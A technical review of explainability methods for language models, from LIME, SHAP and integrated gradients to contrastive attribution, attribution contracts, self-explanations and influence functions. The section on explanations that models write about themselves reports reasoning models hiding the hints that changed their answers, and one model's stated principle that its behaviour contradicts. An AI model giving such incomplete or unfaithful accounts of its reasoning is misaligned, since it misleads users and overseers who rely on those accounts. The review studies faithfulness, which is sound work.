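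Because LIME chooses the copies at random, two runs on the same text can also give different scores. Ribeiro and colleagues expected the weighting to make the method fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that the sampling is a source of uncertainty that analysts should not overlook. Repeating the run with a new random seed shows how much the scores vary for a given text.

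### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made them popular for explaining predictions under the name SHAP. For a text of L tokens, the score of token i is

φᵢ = Σ_T [ |T|! × (L − |T| − 1)! / L! ] × [ v(T with i) − v(T) ]

The sum covers every set T of tokens that excludes token i, |T| is the number of tokens in the set, and v(T) is the model's output when only those tokens are present. Adding the tokens to an empty text in every possible order and averaging the change in output when token i is added gives the same number.

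For "not good", averaging over the two orders gave +0.5 for "good" and −2.0 for "not", the same scores as integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. Both methods treat the terms 2g and −0.5n the same way, since each involves only one word. For the product −3gn, the Shapley average assigns the full −3 to whichever word is added second. Each word is second in half of the orders, so each gets −1.5. Integrated gradients raise g and n together from 0 to 1. When both equal α, the gradient of the product is −3α for each word, which also averages −1.5 along the path.

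Integrated gradients and Shapley values no longer match if the term is −3g²n. Squaring g changes nothing when g is 0 or 1, so the classifier gives the same output for all four possible inputs and the Shapley values stay at +0.5 and −2.0. Integrated gradients now assign 0 to "good" and −1.5 to "not", because they also depend on how the function behaves when a word is partly present. Shapley values depend only on inputs in which each word is either present or absent, which is an advantage for text.

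Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only scores of their kind with three properties. First, the scores and a constant add up to the model's output for the text (completeness). Second, a feature absent from the text scores zero. Third, if a model changes so that a feature's contribution stays the same or grows regardless of which other features are present, its score does not fall. LIME with its usual weights lacks at least one of these properties. But the proof takes v as given, so it doesn't specify how to remove a token, just as the axioms for integrated gradients don't specify a baseline.

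The exact calculation needs the model's output for all 2^L subsets of an input's L tokens. For a sentence pair of 16 tokens, that is 65,536 calls. For a clinical-trial report of 4,761 tokens, the number of calls has more than 1,400 digits.

*Kernel SHAP*, which Lundberg and Lee also introduced, reduces the cost by turning the problem into a regression like LIME's. They showed that the fitted coefficients are exactly the Shapley values if the software uses every copy and gives a copy with k tokens the weight

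π(z) = (L − 1) / [ C(L, k) × k × (L − k) ]

where C(L, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens from L. The weight is infinite for the full text and the empty text, so the fit has to match the model exactly at both. For "not good", this fixes the constant at 0 and the total of the scores at −1.5. Subject to those constraints, +0.5 and −2.0 come closest to the outputs of the two one-word copies. In a ten-word text, a copy that keeps one word or nine has 70 times the weight of a copy that keeps five.

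For longer texts, the analyst estimates the scores from a sample of the copies. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes several other strategies, including sampling combinations of features directly and using shortcuts that work only for particular kinds of model.

| Method | Model calls for L tokens | What the interface must return | Total of the scores | "good" and "not" |
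|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | L + 1 | probabilities | no fixed meaning | −1.0 and −3.5 |
| LIME | the analyst's choice, often thousands | probabilities or labels | no exact match to the output | depends on the weights |
| Exact Shapley values | 2^L | probabilities | output minus output for the empty text | +0.5 and −2.0 |
| Kernel SHAP | the analyst's choice | probabilities | the same | +0.5 and −2.0 if it uses every copy |

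### Background samples and word-filling models

The calculations so far treat an absent word as a blank, whereas Lundberg and Lee treat it as unknown. Their v(T) is the model's average output over all inputs that share the tokens in T. Since nobody can compute that average exactly, software usually approximates it by filling the gaps with values copied from a *background sample* of other inputs. As *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) points out, the scores then explain how a prediction differs from the average prediction, not from the prediction for an empty text. A background sample of n inputs also requires n times as many model calls.

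The choice of background sample can change the conclusion. If no background text contains "good" or "not", the scores for "good" and "not" in "not good" remain +0.5 and −2.0. If half of the background texts contain "not" and none contain "good", the scores become −0.25 and −1.0, which makes the score for "good" negative. The classifier and the text are the same in both cases, but in the second, "good" is scored against texts in which negation is common.

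Although Kernel SHAP fits nothing to a corpus, its scores therefore depend on the corpus that supplies the background sample. An analyst can run it on a clinical-trial report with a background of film reviews and still get scores, but they will compare the report with the average film review, which is rarely useful. Other trial reports would make a more sensible background, but the analyst has to obtain them.

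Even a well-chosen sample creates odd text. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that Kernel SHAP by default fills the gaps without regard to the remaining features, and so assumes that features are independent. Words in a sentence are far from independent, so replacing "good" in "the plot was not good" with a random word could easily produce "the plot was not Tuesday".

Filling the gaps with a word-filling model such as BERT avoids the nonsensical text that removing words can leave. BERT can generate words that fit the gap, and the analyst averages the classifier's predictions over them. But BERT learned which words are likely from its own training corpus, so the explanation also depends on that corpus. If that corpus contained few trial reports, BERT's replacements in a trial report could be poor. BERT may also put the removed word back, since the surrounding words often make it easy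 to guess.

### Text unlike the training data

Deleting words needs no second corpus, but it produces broken text. Feng and colleagues showed the consequences with *input reduction*, which repeatedly removes the word with the lowest importance score while the prediction stays the same. They estimated importance with input times gradient, which picked the same words for removal as leave-one-out in their experiments. If the scores correctly measure importance, the remaining words should be the ones that matter to the prediction.

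DrQA, one of the systems tested, answers questions about a paragraph. Given a paragraph about Nikola Tesla and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", it correctly answered "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. After input reduction shortened the question to the single word "did", DrQA gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

This was typical, as questions shrank to an average of 2.3 words. For another system, BiMPM, which judges whether a second sentence follows from a first, the second sentence shrank to an average of 1.5 words. Unlike the models, people struggled with the reduced texts. Their score on the questions fell from 81 to 32 out of 100, and their accuracy on sentence pairs where the second follows from the first fell from 76 to 28 per cent. When Feng and colleagues showed people a reduced text next to one with words deleted at random,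 people preferred each about half the time.

By the sufficiency measure, "did" is an excellent rationale for the Tesla answer (0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13), though a person would call it absurd. The score may partly reflect a real shortcut, because Feng and colleagues left the paragraph intact and the system could have been guessing from it. But they mainly blame overconfidence. Nobody had trained these systems to become less certain when a question stops making sense, so their confidence does not reliably indicate how much information is left.

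Leave-one-out can be right to give a low score to a word that seems important. In the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", "Broncos" scored lowest, even though the paragraph described where both teams practised. The system's answer didn't depend on the team's name, so the low score correctly reflected a flaw in the system. But in another question, removing one unimportant word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. Scores that change this much are weak evidence of how the system handles the question as a whole.

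DrQA and BiMPM both date from 2017, before BERT. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) studied the problem in transformers and asked what exactly is wrong with using unfamiliar text. They think it is too weak to complain, as people usually do, that nobody can tell whether confidence fell because the text lost information or because it became strange. For one trained model the cause is unambiguous, since the analyst changed the words and the output changed as a result.

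Their own argument is that readers will take these scores as evidence of what a model learned about a word, even when the scores depend partly on factors other than the fine-tuning data. In their example, a BERT model is fine-tuned to label single words as positive or negative. The analyst removes the word by replacing it with the mask token, the symbol that hides words during BERT's pretraining. Every score then compares the prediction for a word with the prediction for the mask token, which never occurred during fine-tuning. That second prediction depends on things like the random starting weights, not on the fine-tuning data, so two equally good classifiers could give the same word different scores. The scores would still accurately describe each model's outputs.

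Hase and colleagues then compared five ways of removing tokens. They fine-tuned ten BERT models and ten of its close relative RoBERTa on each of two datasets, one of sentence pairs and the other of film-review sentences. They removed 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens at random and measured how much accuracy fell. Because all five methods removed the same tokens, the researchers attributed any differences to how unusual the resulting input was for the model.

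Replacing tokens with the mask token and blocking attention to them did best. Replacing token vectors with zeros, the usual baseline for integrated gradients, was up to 10 points worse than using the mask token. Deleting tokens was up to 5 points worse than blocking attention, and filling the gaps with BERT's predictions was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best approach. This last result may not be caused by the strangeness of the input, because a fluent but wrong prediction can change the meaning of a sentence.

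An analyst with only an online interface may have to use deletion, which works anywhere but disturbed the models more in these tests than blocking attention or using the mask token. Blocking attention requires control of the model's internals, and only some models have a mask token.

### Fine-tuning with missing words

The most direct remedy is to include incomplete texts in fine-tuning. Hase and colleagues added a copy of every training text with 50 to 95 per cent of its tokens removed. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. When they later removed tokens at random, the models trained this way were up to 22.9 points more accurate than ordinary models, and the method of removal made little difference.

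But scores for explanations often got worse. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, the best method's comprehensiveness fell from 73 points to 48. Hase and colleagues take this to mean that the higher score was partly an illusion. An ordinary model behaves so erratically on broken text that it is easier to find deletions that send its confidence to 0 or 1.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) developed the idea further in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. Pretraining prepares RoBERTa for masked text, but only when about 15 per cent of the text is masked, and ordinary fine-tuning may remove even that ability. During fine-tuning, the researchers left half of each batch intact and masked the other half, with a new masking rate between 0 and 100 per cent for each text. On average across 16 classification datasets, the resulting models were as accurate on intact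 text as ordinary fine-tuned models. Training took roughly twice as long, and on two artificial datasets the larger version of RoBERTa sometimes failed to train properly.

With every token masked, a classifier should do at least as well as always guessing the most common class. The models fine-tuned with masks met this standard, but the ordinary models did worse. In a statistical test of the models' internal activations, masked texts were also consistently similar to the training data only after fine-tuning with masks.

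Madsen and colleagues then tested nine scoring methods by masking the highest-scoring tokens, recalculating the scores and masking more. If a method is faithful, this should reduce the model's performance faster than masking random tokens. The table gives the area between the two performance curves, in per cent, for film-review sentences and for bAbI-2, an artificial question-answering dataset. Higher is better, and a negative figure means the method did worse than random masking. Every method in the table except gradient length distinguishes words that support the prediction from words that oppose it.

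| Method | Film reviews | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Input times gradient | −3.7 | 19.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Leave-one-out | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Beam search | 56.4 | 41.1 |

Beam search looks for the masking order that does the most damage, so it directly optimises what the test measures. Leave-one-out also has an advantage because it masks tokens, as the test does, yet integrated gradients matched it on bAbI-2. The lead on film reviews is too large to dismiss, but it was measured only on models trained to handle masks. Madsen and colleagues did not measure faithfulness for ordinary models because they considered the test invalid there, so they cannot say how much of the improvement came from their fine-tuning.

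Fine-tuning with masks produces a new model, so this remedy gives up the guarantee that explaining a model cannot affect its performance, which Madsen and colleagues' earlier survey listed among the main attractions of post-hoc methods. Explanations of the new model describe the system in use only if it replaces the old one, which a company may already have deployed. Models such as Steerling-8B, which generates text by filling in masks, don't need the extra step because masks are already part of how they work.

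The remedy also depends on the fine-tuning corpus. A model fine-tuned on masked film reviews has learned to handle film reviews with gaps, but trial reports are still unfamiliar to it, with or without gaps. Hase and colleagues and Madsen and colleagues both tested models on the same kind of text used for fine-tuning, so neither study shows how well the remedy works on other kinds of text.

### Longer texts and limited budgets

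Removing parts of the input takes a lot of compute when documents are long. Leave-one-out would need 4,762 calls for the average trial report, each with nearly the whole report as input. Testing every pair of tokens for effects like negation would take another 11 million calls. LIME lets the analyst fix the number of calls, but a thousand copies cannot determine 4,761 coefficients unless most of them are close to zero. Its Lasso step assumes they are, which is reasonable when a few phrases decide the prediction but not when the evidence is spread over many pages.

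Scoring larger units is a simple way to save calls. Leave-one-out on a report with 200 sentences needs only 201 calls, though the result does not show which words in a sentence mattered. ContextCite, a 2024 method, applies a similar idea to language models that write text. As Nguyen describes it, the method scores the sources in the model's context to explain the probability of the whole response.

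Another option is to use the calls to search for the most important tokens. Hase and colleagues introduced *parallel local search*, which starts from ten random selections of tokens, makes small changes to each, and keeps a change only if it improves the comprehensiveness or sufficiency score. They allowed every method about 1,000 passes through the model. On one of their datasets, Evidence Inference, which asks about the results of clinical trials, the search reached a comprehensiveness of 56 points, compared with 48 for LIME, 43 for the best of many random selections, and 27 for integrated gradients.

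Random selection did surprisingly well, beating LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, by as much as 21.5 points. Only parallel local search consistently beat random selection. But both kinds of search, unlike LIME, use the test score to choose what to select. Their success shows that LIME often misses the selection that would score best on the test, but not that the selections they find describe the model better on any other test. With an ordinary model, a search may simply find strange texts that produce extreme predictions.

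### The impossibility theorem

Shapley values and integrated gradients have the strongest theoretical justification of the methods described so far, largely because they satisfy completeness. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that completeness can make scores useless for some of the questions people use them to answer. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and *linear*. A method is linear in this sense if, when a function is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own part of the sum.

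Even for a function of one variable, a score that satisfies completeness does not show whether a small increase in the input would raise or lower the output. Take f(x) = x and h(x) = 3x − 2x², with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires a score of 1 for both. But increasing x slightly from 1 raises f and lowers h.

The theorem generalises this example. For any two ways a model's output might respond to small changes in a feature, such as rising and falling, there are two models that differ in this way but have the same score for that feature. Any rule that uses the score to tell the two behaviours apart has a worst-case *sensitivity* and *specificity*, the rates at which it correctly identifies each behaviour. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that these rates cannot add up to more than 1, which is the sum a coin flip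 achieves.

The proof makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range of interest.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to include functions that behave as required near the input and then bend in straight segments elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks satisfy this.

Token vectors are continuous, as the theorem assumes, so it applies to integrated gradients on text, but the small changes it considers usually produce vectors that match no word. Bilodeau and colleagues say that their results extend to discrete features with more than a few possible values. This extension does not cover Shapley values that treat each word as present or absent, because such features have only two values.

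Scores that satisfy completeness can still mislead about individual words. Deleting "good" from "not good" raises S, and leave-one-out gets this direction right. The Shapley value of "good" is positive because the average includes a text without "not", which is not the text the analyst asked about.

A worst-case theorem does not establish how often the methods fail in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used SHAP and integrated gradients to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. Both methods were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did on images. They ran no experiments on text, so the size of the problem for language models in practice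 remains unknown.

The theorem does not rule out methods that lack completeness, such as leave-one-out, LIME and plain gradients, but they may still fail. Nguyen points out that it also does not rule out integrated gradients on a mixture-of-experts model, because they are not complete there. Plain gradients reliably show whether the output is sensitive to sufficiently small changes in a feature.

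For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then testing the model directly. Their method tries many random changes and checks whether any of them changes the output. In an example with ten continuous features, they calculate that about 20,000 model calls would detect more than 90 per cent of real sensitivities with no false alarms, provided that the output never changes faster than the features do. Questions about particular words can require far fewer calls. To learn whether removing the word "not" would change a classifier's decision, an analyst needs one more call, on the text without that word.

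## Explaining generated text

Gradients, relevance and deletion all explain a single number, such as S. Generated text involves many such numbers, because the model picks each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. The same methods still work, but the analyst must first choose which token or passage to explain and what to compare it with. The analyst must also decide whether to assign credit to the model's own earlier tokens, since they are part of the input for later ones.

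### One word rather than another

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) discusses a case in which GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Input times gradient usually gives the highest score to the token just before the prediction, which here is "from". This is reasonable, since "from" takes a verb ending in "-ing". But "crying" and "walking" also end in "-ing", so "from" cannot explain why the model predicted "barking" instead of either of them.

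A *contrastive explanation* scores the input for the choice of one token, the target t, over a specified alternative, the *foil* f. The contrastive version of input times gradient is

Sᵢ = xᵢ · ∇ᵢ [ q(t | x) − q(f | x) ]

where xᵢ is the vector of input token i, ∇ᵢ is the gradient with respect to that vector, and q is the model's output for a token, such as its logit. The version based on erasing tokens is

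Sᵢ = [ q(t | x) − q(t | x without i) ] − [ q(f | x) − q(f | x without i) ]

Suppose that erasing "from" lowers the logits of "barking" and "crying" by 5 each, while erasing "dog" lowers "barking" by 3 and "crying" by 0.5. An explanation of "barking" alone gives "from" a score of 5 and "dog" 3. An explanation of "barking" instead of "crying" gives "from" 0 and "dog" 2.5. When the foil is "walking", the explanation in Yin and Neubig's example gives the credit to "stop" rather than "dog", because people want barking stopped.

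The two-word classifier's S is already contrastive, since it is the logit for "positive" minus the logit for "negative". There is only one possible foil with two classes, but a language model has tens of thousands, and the explanation depends on which one the analyst picks.

Contrastive explanation removes the arbitrary choice between logits and log probabilities. A token's log probability is its logit minus a term that is the same for every token, which cancels when the analyst subtracts one token's value from another's. The two therefore give identical contrastive scores, although they can rank the input tokens differently when the analyst explains one token alone. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) also defines a contrastive score as an input token's contribution to the difference between two logits.

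Yin and Neubig tested the idea on pairs such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself", in which an earlier word determines the correct ending. On GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, contrastive scores generally ranked that word higher than ordinary scores did, and ordinary scores did not always beat random ones. But the test assumes that the model relies on the grammatically relevant word, so it partly measures plausibility.

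They also asked ten graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2 had predicted. The students were right 61.4 per cent of the time without an explanation, 64.0 per cent with input times gradient and 65.6 per cent with its contrastive version. The improvement was statistically significant but too small to suggest that the students understood the model well.

### Failures in long responses

Researchers who design a test sentence know the target and the foil in advance, but an analyst investigating a real failure starts with a long, wrong response and has to find both. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attempted this in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* for 926 failures of small Qwen3 models on tests of instruction following, mathematics, coding and multi-step tasks with tools.

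The target was the first token at which the response went wrong. Four language models proposed candidates, and human annotators checked the cases where at least two models agreed. A foil qualified only if substituting it for the target led to a correct response. The model also had to prefer the target to the foil by more than 1 logit, or odds of more than 2.7 to 1. These rules left usable target-foil pairs for 41 per cent of the mathematics failures and 17 to 21 per cent of the others. Looser rules would have admitted more cases, but with foils that might not have fixed the response.

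The usable pairs were often informative. In one case, the prompt forbade commas, but Qwen3-0.6B wrote a comma where "and" would have followed the instruction. AttnLRP, the form of relevance propagation described earlier, showed that the word "commas" in the prompt did not count against the comma in this model, though it clearly did in the larger Qwen3-4B. On three of the four benchmarks, the heat map alone revealed a reason for most of the failures that had usable pairs.

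Tan and colleagues traced relevance through the model's layers, but many mathematics failures remained unexplained. In one, the model wrote that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4, then chose 0 instead of 1 as the next digit. Scores for input tokens can hardly explain such an arithmetic error.

The researchers judged by eye whether a heat map showed the reason for a failure, and people easily find reasons in heat maps. Their masking test is better evidence. Hiding the highest-scoring tokens, about two on average, was enough to stop the model from predicting the wrong token.

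### The attribution contract

Whatever the foil, the analyst must also decide whether the model's earlier output counts as input. Nguyen gives the example of a prompt asking for a French translation of "The dog is black", to which the model responds "Le chien est noir". Most of the credit for "noir" goes to "Le chien est" if every preceding token can receive credit, but to "black" if only the prompt can. Both results can be correct, since the first explains how the model predicted the next word and the second explains where the word's meaning came from.

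Nguyen concludes that scores for generated text have no fixed meaning until the analyst has specified all five items on the earlier checklist, from the model score to the tokens that may receive credit. These choices make up an *attribution contract*, which can take at least three forms for a model that generates text from left to right.

| Question | Score to explain | What stays fixed | What may receive credit |
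|---|---|---|---|
| Which earlier tokens led to this token? | log probability of the token | nothing | prompt and earlier output |
| Which prompt tokens led to this token, given the output so far? | log probability of the token | earlier output | prompt |
| Which prompt tokens led to this passage? | sum of the log probabilities of its tokens | the passage | prompt |

A fixed token keeps its real value in the input, and the method does not vary it. In integrated gradients, for instance, its vector is the same at every point on the path from the baseline to the input.

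The choice of which tokens can receive attribution affects the explanation. Nguyen applied integrated gradients to OLMoE-1B-7B's answers to 120 factual questions, with every preceding token eligible. The model's own earlier output received 29 per cent of the total attribution, the question 25 per cent, the system prompt 10 per cent, and tokens that format the conversation 36 per cent. When Nguyen held the earlier output fixed, about half of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens changed.

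Nguyen uses the term *self-attribution fallacy* for reading the first kind of result as if it concerned only the prompt. Suppose a model invents a fact while summarising a document, and most of the credit for the invented word goes to the words just before it in the summary. A misleading passage in the document could have produced those earlier words, but an analyst might conclude that the document played no part and try to fix how the model generates text instead of examining the passage.

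Inseq and Captum, two software toolkits for computing attribution scores, typically explain the log probability of one next token and assign scores to earlier output as well as to the prompt. Users need to know this before drawing conclusions about a prompt.

Explanations of diffusion language models have to be specified differently, because these models refine a whole passage in stages and have no next token to explain. If such a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", an analyst can ask which prompt words led to that answer, or at which stage the answer became fixed.

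A faithfulness test has to follow the same contract as the scores, so it should alter only the tokens that may receive credit and then measure the probability of the *original* output. Letting the model write a new response would test something else. However, the contract does not determine which question an analyst should ask. Nguyen's percentages also come from a single method and answers of at most 16 tokens, so they may not hold for long responses.

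### Influence through earlier sentences

Holding the earlier output fixed can hide part of the prompt's influence. For example, a model might answer the problem "Anna has 3 boxes of 4 pens. She gives away 5 pens. How many are left?" by writing "3 × 4 = 12" and then "12 − 5 = 7". If the first line stays fixed, removing the sentence about boxes may barely affect the second line, because the first line already contains the 12. The sentence then scores close to zero, although the answer depends on it.

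Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, try to recover this indirect influence with a method called CAGE. It can use any existing attribution method to score how much each piece of generated text is influenced by the text before it, including earlier output. CAGE then sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the influences on each generated piece add up to 1. These scores form a graph whose arrows run from earlier text to later text. To find the influence of a prompt sentence on the answer, CAGE multiplies the scores along each path between them and adds up the products.

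In the pen problem, suppose the first line owes 0.9 to the sentence about boxes and 0.1 to the sentence about giving pens away. The second line owes 0.8 to the first line and 0.2 to the sentence about giving pens away. The usual approach, which Walker and Ewetz call *row attribution*, discards the 0.8 because it belongs to generated text, so the sentence about boxes gets nothing. CAGE gives that sentence 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and gives the other one 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. If the matrix A holds all the direct influences, a single formula gives every total:

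A(I − A)⁻¹ = A + A² + A³ + …

Here I is the identity matrix. A contains the direct influences, A² contains those that pass through one other piece of text, and so on. The series ends because text can influence only what comes after it. This graph links pieces of text, while the attribution graphs that other researchers build from transcoders link features inside the model.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used three datasets:

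- Facts lists nine claims from Wikipedia and asks the model to repeat three of them.
- Math contains arithmetic word problems padded with the words "Unrelated sentence."
- MorehopQA asks questions that require several steps, such as finding a film's director and then counting letters in the director's first name.

They combined CAGE with five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and the removal of whole sentences, and compared each combination with row attribution. In the main test, they replaced prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. The results for two versions of this measure follow.

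| Datasets | Models | Comparisons won by CAGE | Average gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MorehopQA and Facts | Llama 3 8B, Qwen 3 8B | 40 of 40 | 11% | 30% |
| MorehopQA and Facts | Llama 3 3B, Qwen 3 4B | 40 of 40 | 11% | 28% |
| Math | all four | 40 of 40 | 16% | 37% |

These results seem less decisive on closer inspection. Some of the improvements are tiny, such as the change from 0.185 to 0.184 on Facts, and the two measures are not independent because they rely on the same kind of deletion. Both also alter the input, which again raises the problem of text unlike anything in training. Two of the five attribution methods compute their scores using the same replacement as the test.

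On Math, Walker and Ewetz also checked the scores without altering the input, by counting how many of the relevant sentences received a roughly equal share of the credit. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. The check assumes that the model relied on all the relevant sentences about equally, which nobody has established. They did not compare CAGE with ContextCite.

Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE's graph as an abstraction, not a direct account of the model's internal computation. CAGE also discards negative scores, which could hide the evidence that mattered in the comma example, where the question was whether "commas" counted against the comma. They argue that negative numbers cancel or grow out of control along long paths. In a small test on Qwen 3 8B, allowing negative scores and dropping the rescaling made CAGE clearly worse when it was based on sentence removal (0.214 instead of 0.186,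 where lower is better), but made almost no difference when it was based on attention times integrated gradients (0.354 instead of 0.351).

### Reasons the model writes itself

A user can also ask a language model to explain its answer. This needs no gradients, baseline or separate explainer, and it works on any text the model accepts. Such an explanation is test-based when it points to parts of the input. But the model learned to write explanations in training, whereas a gradient is calculated from the model's weights, so the written explanation is not guaranteed to match the computation that produced the answer.

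A model's stated reason can influence its answer only if the model writes the reason first, because the reason then becomes part of the input for the answer. Such a reason, known as a *chain of thought*, may still leave out other things that influenced the answer.

Researchers test for such omissions by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) did this with 498 multiple-choice questions and 12 open-weight reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7 per cent of cases for Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. The rate was 53.9 per cent for hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user, lower than for most other types of hint.

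Users who see only the final answer are also less likely to see the hint mentioned. A keyword search found mentions of it in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts, compared with 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but a final answer could also omit the hint simply because it summarises the reasoning.

These percentages depend on how researchers recognise an acknowledgement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also warns that searching for words can mislead, because a model may mention a hint that had no effect on its reasoning.

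Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, test what an explanation reveals instead of looking for one particular omission. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to answer questions such as whether a described patient has heart disease, and to explain each answer. Five other models then predicted the answer to a similar question in which at most two details differed, once with the explanation and once without. The result is the *normalised simulatability gain*:

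NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80, it removes a third of the errors, so NSG is 0.10/0.30, or 33 per cent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 per cent. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations also help people make such predictions, though the measured benefit depends on how researchers construct the similar questions.

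To test whether these gains come from the model's knowledge of itself, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model from another family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, NSG fell from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent, and the drop was smaller for the other families. A model's own explanation therefore has an advantage, but most of the benefit comes from having any sensible explanation of the answer.

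Some explanations failed badly, which the average does not show. Depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading about 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a vehicle continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. NSG also varied by subject, averaging 43 per cent for questions about diabetes but only 6 per cent for moral dilemmas.

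A model can also explain an answer by editing the input so that the answer should change. For "not good", it might delete "not". Running the model on the edited text then shows whether its prediction flips. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on film reviews and sentence pairs. The proportion of edits that flipped the model's own prediction rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. This may reflect greater skill at the task rather than better insight into the model's own predictions, because a skilled model can write a clearly positive review without using any information about why it classified the original as negative.

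Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to identify the key words behind a prediction before editing them. This made the edits smaller and the explanations more plausible, since the edits agreed more closely with the words that human annotators had marked. It also made the explanations less faithful, since the edits flipped the model's prediction less often.

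## Tracing an output to training examples

A token score can show that the word "sublime" led a classifier to call a film review positive, but not where the classifier learned what "sublime" implies. Training-based methods rank training examples by how much they contributed to the output. The most direct way to measure an example's contribution is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the outputs. This applies leave-one-out deletion to the training set and requires a complete training run for every example. Influence functions use the trained model to estimate the effect of removing an example. Other methods search for training text that resembles the input or the output, which takes less compute but doesn't measure how much that text contributed to the output.

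### Influence functions

Training looks for the parameters θ, meaning all the network's weights, that give the lowest average loss over n examples:

θ̂ = argmin (1/n) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ)

The loss L is high when the model predicts an example badly. The influence function follows from this in three steps.

1. Give one training example z a small extra weight ε. The best parameters, θ(ε), now minimise (1/n) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ).
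2. Follow the change in the parameters. At the minimum, the gradient of this sum is zero whatever the value of ε. Differentiating that condition at ε = 0 gives H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z). H is the Hessian of the average loss, this time with respect to the parameters and not the input.
3. Follow the change in the loss on a test example x. By the chain rule, dL(x)/dε = −∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

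Removing z means setting ε to −1/n, so the loss on x should change by about (1/n) ∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z). If this number is positive, z helped the model predict x. Some papers print the formula with the opposite sign, in which case a negative number means z helped.

In a very simple model, the Hessian makes the estimated effect of removing a review larger when the review's word is rarer. Suppose each training review contains a single word, each word has one weight w, and the loss is half the squared difference between w and the label, which is 1 for positive and 0 for negative. "Good" appears in 1,000 reviews and "sublime" in 10, and 80 per cent of each word's reviews are positive, so both weights are 0.8. For a positive review with either word, the gradient of the loss is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. The Hessian's entry for a word is the proportion of reviews that contain it. Removing one positive review therefore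 changes the weight by an estimated −0.2/1,000 = −0.0002 for "good" and −0.2/10 = −0.02 for "sublime".

Retraining would lower the weight of "sublime" to 7/9, a change of −0.022. The loss on another positive "sublime" review would rise by 0.0047, more than the estimated 0.0040. Without the Hessian, the "good" review and the "sublime" review would seem equally influential, although 999 other reviews help determine the weight of "good" and only nine others help determine that of "sublime".

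### The inverse Hessian at scale

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so a model with 8 billion parameters has a Hessian with 64 quintillion entries. Software avoids building it by estimating the product H⁻¹ ∇L(x) once for each test example, then multiplying the result by the gradient of every training example. The traditional algorithm estimates that product through repeated small corrections, often thousands of them, and each takes at least as much computation as calculating a gradient.

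Sun and colleagues describe an implementation of influence functions that ran 80 times faster than the original and gave highly correlated results. It considered only the training examples closest to the test input, used better settings for the Hessian calculation, and divided the work among several processors. These changes made influence functions practical for models like BERT, but language models soon became more than a hundred times larger.

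*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) extended the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. It used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and replaces its part of the Hessian with two much smaller matrices. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its part of the Hessian has 16 trillion entries. The two smaller matrices have 1 million and 16 million entries.

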